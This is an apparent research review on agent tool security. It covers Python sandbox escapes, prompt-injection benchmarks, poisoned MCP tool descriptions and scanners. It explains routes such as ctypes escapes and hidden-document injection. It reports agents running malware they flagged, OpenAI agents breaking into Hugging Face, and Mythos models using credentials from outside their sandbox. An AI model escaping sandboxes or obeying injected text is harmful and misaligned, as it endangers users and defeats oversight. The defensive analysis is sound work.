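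A list of forbidden names protects only against the routes its author thought of. In 2026, this was a problem for PraisonAI, an agent framework. Its `execute_code` tool ran Python in a separate process, with fewer built-in functions and a list of blocked attributes (values or functions attached to an object). According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-486* (2026), code could escape through the information that Python attaches to an error. This mode, the default, blocked 11 attribute names, while the tool's other mode blocked more than 30. Using the longer list in both modes would close this route, but that list might still be incomplete.

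A list of blocked names is hard to make complete because numbers, functions, modules and errors in Python are all objects, and objects hold references to other objects. Code that starts with a harmless value may follow these references to a function that opens files or imports modules, without using the name that the developer blocked. Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, a study for the security company Cyera, point out that the available routes change with the Python version and with the modules an application has already loaded. A list that worked last year may therefore fail after a library update.

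Permitted libraries create another gap, because they were written for programmers who already had full access to the machine. Agenta, a platform for developing applications on language models, let users supply code to evaluate a model's answers. It restricted that code with RestrictedPython, which permits only part of the language, but it also classed the numerical library numpy as safe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-6* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could escape the sandbox as a result. Agenta fixed the flaw in version 0.48.1. The code came from users, but the restriction would have been no stronger against a model's code.

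Some permitted libraries are dangerous even when they work as designed. Hugging Face gives the example of an image library that an agent could use to fill the disk with thousands of pictures. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) concerns a library for sending web requests. Code in smolagents could use it to make the server contact addresses an attacker chooses, which might include internal services the attacker could not reach directly.

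### The restricted interpreter in smolagents

smolagents made a more serious attempt at restriction than a list of names. Instead of passing the model's code to `exec`, Hugging Face wrote its own interpreter, `LocalPythonExecutor`. It first turns the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of each operation, and then carries out the operations one at a time. It refuses imports that the developer has not authorised, stops after a fixed number of operations, and raises an error for any operation that Hugging Face has not defined. In April 2025 Hugging Face added an inspection of every value that an operation returns, to block dangerous functions and modules that code had reached indirectly.

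Researchers still found ways out of the interpreter. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) describes an escape in version 1.14.0 that used approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host, and lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* notes that the interpreter failed to contain the code despite checking it before and during execution.

Another escape became public in September 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* attributes it to incomplete checks on the special attributes that Python uses internally. An attacker had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Version 1.21.0 included a fix, but in March 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* reported that the fix was incomplete in a development version of 1.25.0. The advisory names three of the interpreter's functions, including the ones that handle function calls and updates to variables. An interpreter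 built this way has to apply the same rule in every part that handles an object, because one omission is enough for an escape. According to the advisory, Hugging Face did not respond to the report.

Hugging Face warned early on that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure, but in early 2025 its documentation presented the interpreter as a first layer of security and said the company had never seen it damage a machine. *Python code executors*, Hugging Face's 2026 reference page, is blunter, stating that the local executor "is not a security sandbox." It directs developers with untrusted code to executors that run it elsewhere, in Docker containers or in sandboxes from the companies E2B, Modal and Blaxel.

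This description fits the evidence better. The interpreter is useful against a model's honest mistakes, such as importing a module that the task doesn't need or writing a loop that never ends, but an attacker who can influence the code needs to find only one gap. `CodeAgent` used the local executor by default, so a developer who never chose an executor would have been relying on a control that its makers do not consider a security boundary.

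Developers can also weaken the interpreter themselves by authorising additional imports, for example to let an agent query a database or fetch a web page. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, recommends against this. It suggests that developers limit the model's Python to logic, mathematics, text handling and calls to other tools, and write a narrow tool for each outside service. In the running example, the model's program would add up the costs but get the notes through `read_note`, which can check each path.

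### Boundaries outside the interpreter

Code that escapes a restriction inside Python can do whatever the surrounding process can do, so the remaining options restrict the process from outside, and they protect different things. In the table, the kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices.

| Boundary | What enforces it | What it protects | What the code can still reach |
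|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction inside Python | The interpreter running the code | The application, against mistakes and known tricks | Everything the application can reach, after one escape |
| Separate process | The operating system's separation of memory | The application's variables, and its survival if the code crashes | Files, networks and programs open to the same account |
| Container | The host's kernel | Host files and processes that the operator has not shared | Shared files and networks, and the host's kernel |
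| WebAssembly runtime | The runtime and the program that embeds it | Memory outside the code's own region | Every function that the embedding program makes available |
| Virtual machine | Software that runs a separate kernel for the code | The host's kernel, files and processes | Folders, passwords and networks that the operator connects to it |

Running code in a separate process adds little protection unless the operating system also restricts that process's rights. PraisonAI, for example, ran code in a separate process, and OSV still rated the escape 9.9 out of 10. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application cannot make up for missing operating system limits, because it can inspect a tool call before the call runs but cannot monitor or control a new process once it has started. Operating system limits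 apply to every process in the sandbox, however it was started.

Containers can impose such limits, but they share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. NVIDIA therefore recommends virtual machines, which give the code its own kernel. In 2023 Liu and colleagues doubted that server sandboxes were practical for these frameworks, because the sandboxes were too large for lightweight applications and strict limits might stop the framework from working. The objection about size is now much weaker. According to Hugging Face's documentation, Blaxel's virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds. Strict limits can still interfere with legitimate work, since an analysis that needs a file from the host cannot run until someone shares the file.

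The software that connects an application to its sandbox can also have vulnerabilities. llm-sandbox, a Python library that runs model-written code in containers, put file paths into shell commands without proper quoting and did not check where copied files would go. The security company Aikido (2026) reports that attackers could run commands inside the container (command injection) or reach locations outside the intended directories (path traversal). Version 0.3.35 fixes both flaws.

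The sandbox also has to return results to the application. The remote executor in smolagents accepted them in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025), an attacker could use this to run code in the installation that received the data. Isolated code could therefore have attacked the application by returning a result. The executor now accepts only JSON unless a developer turns pickle on, and the documentation advises doing so only if the execution environment is fully trusted.

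### Python in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that browsers and other software can run inside a fixed region of memory. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to this format. Developers like it because it starts inside an existing JavaScript application, with no container or separate service to manage.

NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* proposes running the model's Python this way in the user's browser. The server never runs the code, and the browser's own sandbox restricts what a malicious program can do. Other projects run Pyodide on a server or in a desktop application, where the JavaScript around it may have access to files, passwords and other programs.

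Tokarev and Pearl examined seven products that used Pyodide, including smolagents, a separate LangChain project called langchain-sandbox, and Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere. All seven restricted Python by blocking certain modules or functions, and code could bypass the restrictions in every one. The products had not blocked `ctypes`, a standard module for calling C functions. Python code could use it to call functions that Pyodide's build tools had included for communicating with the surrounding JavaScript, and some of those functions run any JavaScript they receive. The code could therefore escape through functions that the host had made available, without breaching the WebAssembly memory boundary.

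What escaped code could do depended on the JavaScript host. Four of the products could run Pyodide in Node.js, which normally gives code all the privileges of its process. smolagents used Deno, which allows access to files, networks and programs only where the developer permits it. But smolagents let Deno start programs so that agents could run tools, and escaped code could do the same. In langchain-sandbox, Tokarev and Pearl found a route that Deno's setting for starting programs did not control.

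The projects responded differently:

| Project | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | CVE-2025-68668 | Moved Python to separate runners |
| Grist, a spreadsheet | CVE-2026-24002 | Moved to Deno with restricted permissions in version 1.7.9 |
| smolagents | CVE-2026-10613 | Removed the WebAssembly executor |
| Terrarium | CVE-2026-61522 | Archived the project without repairing this flaw |
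| langchain-sandbox | None listed | Archived the project |

smolagents used its WebAssembly executor only if a developer selected it. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), the package page for the 14 May release, still listed it as a way to secure code agents. Anyone who selected it in that version or an earlier one should switch to another executor, because updating the package alone leaves the application without the executor it was set up to use.

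The makers of the other two products, stlite and cibuildwheel, changed no code and said that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolating it. Tokarev and Pearl accept that position for a library whose documentation states the requirement clearly. For products that run untrusted code, they recommend removing `ctypes` and the unneeded functions behind it, and running the whole interpreter in a container or another environment that the operating system isolates.

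## Can the model be relied on to write safe arguments?

Most of the flaws described so far do damage only when a model writes a dangerous argument. A model that never wrote one would protect every tool it used, including tools whose developers had not yet fixed them.

### The case for defending at the model

The model has information that an executor lacks. When `read_note` receives the path of the payroll file, its code cannot determine whether the call came from a user's question about salaries or from an instruction in a supplier's document. The model's input contains both the request and the document, so the model can compare them before it writes a call. If the user wanted Monday's notes, the model can refuse to use the planted path, replace it with the right one, or ask which file the user meant.

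The model's judgement matters most when a harmful call stays within every tool's limits. No executor would stop a permitted mail tool from sending a note to the wrong person, or the agent in Adam and colleagues' example from publishing a private key. A model that recognised the problem would not make the call.

Training a model also helps with more tools than repairing them one at a time. Ananto and colleagues confirmed bugs on 118 MCP servers, each of which needs its own fix, and some may never get one. A laboratory that makes its model more resistant to prompt injection reduces the risk for everyone who uses that model with any of those servers.

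OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company tried to speed up this work by training a model to attack its other models. The training used self-play, in which a model improves by competing against another model or a copy of itself. OpenAI wanted to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. It says that existing methods of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) did not scale, and that its latest models already scored near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests.

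### Figures from the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests and is dated 24 July, includes results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The figures below show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes most of them in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

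| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and according to The Decoder no attack succeeded. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also look for cases that a test left out.

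OpenAI's results depend on how the hostile text arrives. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the GPT-5.6 system card reports a low success rate for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for attacks that come through tools and outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the same pattern in OpenAI's October figures, with 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads mail and web pages for its user.

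Readers cannot rank the laboratories by comparing these documents. In a comparison that predates Opus 5, VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered one setting, used known attacks and gave a single score. Google published no prompt injection result for Gemini 3.

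Gray Swan has since begun publishing its own tests of many developers' models, including some released in November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models did nearly as well. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An operator can use such results to choose a model, but the developer of a public MCP server can't, because people may connect to it with any model.

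All these benchmarks measure how often a model follows an attacker's instruction. None measures how often a model writes a path or command that takes a tool outside its limits, which can also happen when the model guesses wrong about a file. A low rate of following injected instructions is therefore only indirect evidence that a model writes safe arguments.

### Eighteen models with access to a command line

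Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, looked at what models actually passed to their tools. They gave agents access to a Linux command line and tried to make them install malware. The 18 models were current in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team delivered the malicious instruction by three routes:

| Route of the instruction | Models that ran the malware |
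|---|---|
| The attacker typed it into the agent's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| The agent retrieved a document with hidden text | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent read such a document and passed the command on | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages measure how many models were vulnerable, not how often attacks worked. The team wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and classed a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded, so a model could resist 17 of 18 attempts and still count as vulnerable. Still, the most effective version of the hidden-document attack had a success rate of 77.8%. The team also gave the agents minimal instructions to measure the models without extra hardening, so a carefully configured product might have done better.

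Five models identified the typed command as malicious but ran it anyway. In the hidden-document test, every vulnerable model also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect that anything else had happened.

An agent with an unrestricted command line has few limits to exceed, so these results concern prompt injection more than tool arguments. Lupinacci and colleagues tested tool arguments more directly in a smaller follow-up experiment with GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the command line with a tool intended only to run `ping`, a program that checks whether a network address responds. The attack was ordinary command injection. When it came from the prompt or a retrieved document, all three models wrote an argument that contained both the address and the attacker's command, and the machine ran the command along with `ping`.

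When the request came from another agent instead, no malicious command ran. The receiving model extracted only the network address, which was all the tool needed. The team attributes this to the tool's limited scope and to the lack of any text pressing the receiving model to comply.

This is the study's best evidence that the model can act as a defence, since it turned a dangerous value into a safe one. But when the team switched to a file-search program with an option for starting other programs, the attack succeeded on all three models, even when the request came from another agent. The models may have extracted the address only because the `ping` tool takes one, without recognising an attack. A tool that accepted only a valid network address would have blocked the injected command by every route.

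AI labs have replaced most of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about Opus 5 or GPT-6. The difference between the two tools is likely to last longer, because it depends on what a program can do with its arguments as well as on how the model behaves.

### What six models refused in OpenClaw

In March 2026, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested newer models in OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose patch tool could write outside its workspace. They ran 47 attack scenarios with each of six models and counted how many the system blocked. They then repeated the tests with a call check of their own design:

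| Model | Blocked by OpenClaw and the model | Blocked with the added check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The first column mostly reflects the models' own refusals, because OpenClaw relied mainly on the model for its security. So the same agent, with the same tools, blocked 39 attacks using one model and 8 using another. An operator who switches models to save money may lose most of this protection, even if the rest of the agent's configuration stays the same.

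The added check allows commands on a safe list, looks for signs of malicious intent and known attack patterns, and holds risky calls until a person approves them. It blocked eight more attacks for GPT 5.3 Codex but only one more each for Gemini and DeepSeek, the two models that needed the most help. DeepSeek carried out all three attacks that disguised a command by encoding it, with or without the check. Shan and colleagues leave for future work how well real operators would make approval decisions and how much useful work the check would interrupt.

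Sandbox escape was among the weakest categories. On average, the system blocked only 17% of escape attempts, and Claude, the best performer, blocked one in three. The three scenarios were a relative path leading out of the workspace, an absolute path to a system log, and a symbolic link to a file outside the workspace. Most models treated them as normal file requests.

The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only three scenarios and six models. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse in all three scenarios. A computer's owner may have a good reason to read a system log, and a model that always refused would be a poor assistant. Shan and colleagues conclude that the models were judging the intent of a request, whereas a sandbox boundary depends on where a file is. They recommend running such agents in containers or virtual machines.

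### Why refusal is a weak boundary

A dangerous value can look ordinary. The model can't tell from the path `/work/notes/summary` alone whether the file is a link to the salary file. The model could first use another tool to check for a link, but another program could replace the file after the check and before the executor opens it.

In other cases the danger comes from code that is not in the model's input. The same search text can be safe or unsafe depending on whether the executor uses a shell, and the tool's description and schema may not reveal that, as with bytebot. A model that refused every value a badly written tool might mishandle would reject many legitimate file names and search phrases.

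A model's refusal is also a matter of probability, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that model, released in 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% within a hundred. Gray Swan measured lower rates, 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail early.

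The newer figures show the same weakness, but with lower success rates. Schneier quotes a success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Limiting attempts per conversation only partly helps, because an attacker who plants text on a popular web page gets a new attempt each time someone's agent reads it.

The rate also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced that rate to 57.1%. A team that tested its agent only on coding would have missed the risk in the graphical interface.

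Asking another model to approve the calls does not remove the uncertainty. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that text planted in a software library could lead two widely used coding agents to run an attacker's program when an AI classifier approved their commands automatically.

An executor's check can fail too, but a correct fix closes that route for every model. Training a model against a known attack only makes similar attacks less likely to work, and the laboratory has to measure again with the next model. Schneier similarly writes of the Opus 5 results that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

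### What training does contribute

Training reduces the number of dangerous calls that reach the other defences. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. If that improvement carries over to real use, fewer attacks will reach a tool with an undiscovered flaw, and a person who approves calls will have fewer bad ones to catch. Training is also the main protection against misuse of tools that work as designed.

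The same training can affect what a model does when nobody is attacking it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. This shows that harmful actions can arise without an outside attacker, and in such cases the model's own restraint matters more.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026. The comparison does not separate the effect of training from other differences between the models,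 but it shows that a capable model does not necessarily use every escape route it finds.

The result may not fully carry over to real work. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Even in the test, the model used something from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios, or more than 50.

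## What scanning tool descriptions finds and misses

An organisation usually can't retrain the model it uses, but it can check the tool descriptions the model reads. A description scanner searches an MCP server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions and misleading claims, usually before anyone installs the server.

### Why descriptions are worth checking

A description can influence the model before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* explains that every description enters the model's input as soon as a client connects to the server, so an instruction hidden in one can affect how the model uses other tools, including those from other servers.

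The company tested a tool description containing an instruction to add a command before every shell command, with an invented technical reason for doing so. The added command would have opened the user's home directory to every account on the machine. Claude Desktop and the other clients in the test followed the instruction when they used other tools.

Asking for approval before each call to the malicious server would not have stopped the attack, because the model never had to call that server. A user might have noticed the extra command when approving calls to the other tools. But Trail of Bits points out that people often use AI assistants for work at the edge of their expertise, where they are least likely to spot a harmful addition. Scanning can remove the instruction before the model reads it.

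Scanning a description is also much easier than testing a tool. Ananto and colleagues found 1,404 Python and JavaScript repositories that offered at least one tool. They installed 482 and listed their tools, but a test call succeeded on only 273 of them. A scanner can read the descriptions of the rest without running any tools.

### How scanners judge a description

The simplest scanners search for suspicious wording. Cisco's MCP Scanner includes ten sets of pattern rules written for YARA, a tool that security teams also use to recognise malware. The rules cover credential theft, command injection and tool poisoning (hiding instructions in a tool's description). Pattern rules are fast and produce the same result every time, but an attacker can often avoid them by rewording the text.

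Other scanners use a language model to check whether a description looks malicious, or a smaller model trained to recognise prompt injection. These can catch a reworded instruction, but they can also flag harmless descriptions, which often contain instructions such as "Execute the SQL statement". In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a detector called DataSentinel. It flagged between 85.5% and 100% of harmless descriptions, depending on the benchmark, so they left it out of their main tests.

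A scanner can also compare a tool's description with its source code. This can reveal that a tool described as only searching files deletes them, but it requires access to the code, which an operator may not have if someone else hosts the server. Cisco's scanner combines all three methods, so it is only partly a description scanner. One of its three analysers follows data through each function and compares the result with the developer's explanatory text in the code.

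Some scanners also check for changes to tools. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, lists "tool pinning" as a feature of MCP-Scan, a scanner from Invariant Labs. Pinning records the approved version of a tool so that a later change raises an alert. Trail of Bits recommends such alerts for descriptions, since a server could offer a harmless description at first and replace it later. It also advises operators to disconnect servers they don't use, which keeps those servers' descriptions out of the model's input.

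### Two tools with the same description

Suppose two developers each publish a `read_note` tool with the same description and schema:

```
description (both):   Reads a text file under /work/notes
argument (both):      path (string, required)

first executor:       open the file at path

second executor:      find the canonical path
                      refuse it if it is outside /work/notes
                      open the file
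```

Both tools return Monday's notes, but only the second blocks a request for the payroll file. The difference is in their code and has no effect until a tool receives a request like that.

A scanner that reads only the tool list receives identical text for both tools, so it has to return the same result for both. Neither description contains a hidden instruction. The first developer described the tool's purpose honestly but left a check out of the code.

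Comparing the description with the code might reveal the flaw in the first tool, if the scanner treats "under /work/notes" as a restriction the code must enforce. But if the description were only "Reads a text file", the unrestricted code would match it, and the payroll file would be just as exposed.

Tests on deliberately malicious servers show a similar gap. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's pattern rules on the tool lists from 1,907 agent sessions, some involving servers that the testers had tampered with. The rules flagged 15.9% of the malicious cases and 16.3% of the harmless ones, so an attack did not make an alert more likely. They missed reworded instructions and changes that affected only the server's code. The scanner's other two analysers, which were not tested, might have done better.

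*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested MCP-Scan on 120 malicious servers, ten generated for each of 12 kinds of attack. MCP-Scan detected four, all with poisoned descriptions. Many of the attacks were in other parts of the server, such as its configuration or startup code, so the low score mostly reflects how little of a server its tool descriptions cover.

### How ToFu turns a description into a test

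Ananto and colleagues use descriptions to test tools. Their program, ToFu, infers from a description what the tool should refuse, then runs the tool to check whether it does. For example, if a description mentions a file within a workspace, ToFu tests whether the tool will open a file outside it.

ToFu works in five steps:

1. It collects the tool's description and schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads them and selects suitable security checks from a library of 74. Some general checks, such as those for crashes, run on every tool.
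3. The model adapts known hostile values to the tool's arguments, producing about 11 starting inputs for each tool.
4. A fuzzer varies these inputs and calls the tool repeatedly for 60 seconds, keeping every call valid under the schema.
5. Ordinary code decides whether each call broke a limit. The language model has no part in this decision.

Ananto and colleagues write each check as

```
S = ⟨A, G, O, I⟩
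```

where *A* specifies which arguments the check applies to, *G* the hostile values to try, *O* the security property that should hold, and *I* the events to record. For `read_note`, *A* would cover arguments with names like `path` or `file`, and *G* would include paths that lead out of the notes directory. *O* would require every file the tool opens to be inside that directory, and *I* would be a record of the files opened. The tester has to supply the location of the permitted directory, because it depends on how the operator has set up the tool.

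ToFu places 21 kinds of monitor inside tools written in Python to detect violations when a call appears to succeed. The monitors record events such as opening a file, starting another program or connecting to a network address. The first `read_note` would fail the path check even though it returned its result normally.

ToFu has no such monitors for tools written in JavaScript, so it has to judge them by their response. It reports a violation if

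```
V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)
```

Here *V(x)* means that the check classes the value *x* as hostile, *Reject* means that the tool *T* refused it, and *E* stands for any side effects ToFu could observe. ToFu looks for a hostile value that the tool accepted.

Whether a response counts as a refusal depends on the tool. Before testing starts, the language model assigns one of three rules to each check of this kind: the tool must return an error, it may return a harmless result such as an empty list, or it is meant to accept the value. The last rule prevents ToFu from reporting a program designed to run code just because it does so.

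One tool that failed takes screenshots of web pages. Its schema requires a string for the page's address, and its code checked only that the string was a valid address. But a browser can also open addresses that refer to files on the computer it runs on. When ToFu supplied one, the tool returned a picture of the file and reported success. Only the word "webpage" in the description showed that the tool should have refused the address. A fix would accept only web addresses and block those that lead to internal services.

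A tool's response is weaker evidence of a bug than a record of what the program did, because a tool might accept a hostile-looking value and do nothing harmful with it. ToFu reported 508 possible bugs. In 326 of them, it observed a dangerous operation or found hostile text copied unchanged into the output. In the other 182, the only evidence was that the tested tool had accepted a value it should have refused. Ananto and colleagues reviewed all 508, rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified bugs.

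### What the 253 bugs were

The bugs affected 343 tools on 118 of the 273 servers:

| Type of bug | Number | What the tool does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Returns hostile text unchanged, which may run as code if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Uses a file outside its permitted directory |
| Log injection | 58 | Writes text to its log that can create false entries |
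| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts a network address it should refuse |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sends out data that it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | Runs a command hidden in an argument |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to delete a file after use |

Path traversal and command injection make up only about a quarter of the total. The harm that reflected output and log injection can do depends on which program or person reads the text next.

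The descriptions were useful mainly for choosing the right checks. When Ananto and colleagues ran all 74 checks on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled. On tools that ToFu had not flagged, over 90% of these reports were false. The full run also found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed, five of them in a WordPress server that would fetch any address it received. ToFu missed these five because the model had chosen a check that worked only on Python tools, and the server was written in JavaScript.

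A tool can be unsafe even if ToFu reports no bugs in it. Three runs with the same settings each reported about 430 possible bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three. ToFu also tests one call at a time, so it would miss an attack like Cyata's, in which one server wrote a dangerous configuration file and another later used it.

Anyone running such tests should use a sandbox, because four servers affected the team's own test machine. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it did not own.

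### Why the scanner counts are not a ranking

Ananto and colleagues ran five other programs on the same 273 servers:

| Program | What it does | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool for security problems | 119 | 71 |
| ToFu | Runs tools with hostile values | 118 | n/a |
| CodeQL | Searches source code for known types of flaw | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Tests whether an agent can use a tool correctly from its documentation | 92 | 56 |
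| VIPER-MCP, first stage | Traces arguments through source code to dangerous operations | 48 | 36 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Checks descriptions and compares them with code | 46 | 23 |

The programs were looking for different things, so their results can't be used to rank Cisco's scanner last. Cisco's pattern rules, which alone accounted for 29 of its 46 servers, match words that describe powerful actions, such as running a PowerShell script or sending an email. An operator may well want to know that a server offers those actions, even if its tools check every argument properly.

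One server in the comparison connects agents to Sitecore, a system for managing websites. Cisco's scanner reported 44 findings on that server, and ToFu reported none. ToFu called all 123 of the server's tools, but only one succeeded because the others needed a login. On a media-processing server, ToFu confirmed a path traversal, while Cisco's scanner found nothing.

The choice of servers also favoured ToFu. The 273 servers were chosen because their tools could run on the test machine, but a program that only reads text or code could have scanned many of those left out. The counts were also not checked equally. Manual review reduced ToFu's count from 147 servers to 118, while the Cisco and CodeQL figures count servers with potential problems. Even when two programs flagged the same server, they may have found different faults in it.

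A clean result from Cisco's scanner is weak evidence that a server handles tool arguments safely. ToFu found a bug on 23 of the 46 servers that the scanner flagged (50%) and on 95 of the 227 that it passed (42%). For VIPER-MCP, which follows arguments through the code, the corresponding figures are 75% and 36%. An operator checking how a server handles its arguments would learn more from a program that examines the code or runs it.

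### Too many alerts

A scanner can also fail by warning about almost everything. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different MCP servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,000 running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the team checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often disagreed with each other.

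A warning that applies to nearly every server doesn't help an operator choose between them. Staff who have to check every alert may also start to dismiss them and miss the server that does contain a hidden instruction.

Dai and colleagues found far fewer false alarms. Except for DataSentinel, the malicious-description detectors they tested flagged at most 1.3% of the harmless descriptions in three benchmarks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because separating clean descriptions from poisoned ones is a narrower task than rating the risk of a whole server, and a scanner that is useful for the narrower task may still rate servers poorly.

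### When the description doesn't match the code

Two studies in 2026 measured how often a tool's description is wrong about what its code does. One, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), examined 10,240 MCP servers with MCPDiFF, which uses language models to summarise the functions in a server's code and the features listed in its documentation, then compares the two. About 13% of servers had substantial mismatches.

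One server connects agents to a stock-trading service, but its documentation omitted that it could submit and cancel orders. Another was described as having read-only access to GitHub but contained a function for changing user information. Severe mismatches were rare among the most popular servers, though even widely used ones sometimes differed from their documentation.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared individual tools. They define a mismatch in a tool *T* as

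```
DCI(T) = (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

where Φ is what the tool does and Ψ is its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if its actual function differs from the one it claims, or if it has an effect that its description leaves out.

The program DCIChecker collects the code behind each tool, following function calls up to three levels deep. It then asks a language model whether the tool's description is consistent with the code, and separately whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a further prompt to decide between them.

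Asking both questions matters because the wording influences the model's answer. On 400 real tools that the team had checked by hand, DCIChecker found 47% of the mismatches with only the first question. With only the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false. With both questions and the deciding prompt, it found 97%, and 96% of its reports were correct.

That 97% probably overstates the share of mismatches DCIChecker finds in general. It flagged only about one tool in nine, but flagged tools made up half of the 400 checked. Among the 200 unflagged tools, it had missed five mismatches. At that rate, it would have missed nearly 380 mismatches across all the tools it passed and found about 83% of the total. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five cases.

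Shi and colleagues found mismatches between description and code in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) and on 775 of 2,214 servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common problem, in 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description of something the code did not do.

The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues rated whole servers and ignored functions that were described but missing from the code, because they were looking for concealed functions. Shi and colleagues counted missing functions, which can be dangerous if they concern safety. One tool they found was described as running database queries "safely", but it accepted any query and saved the changes. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing a financial order, but it placed the order immediately. A model relying on either description might write an argument it otherwise wouldn't.

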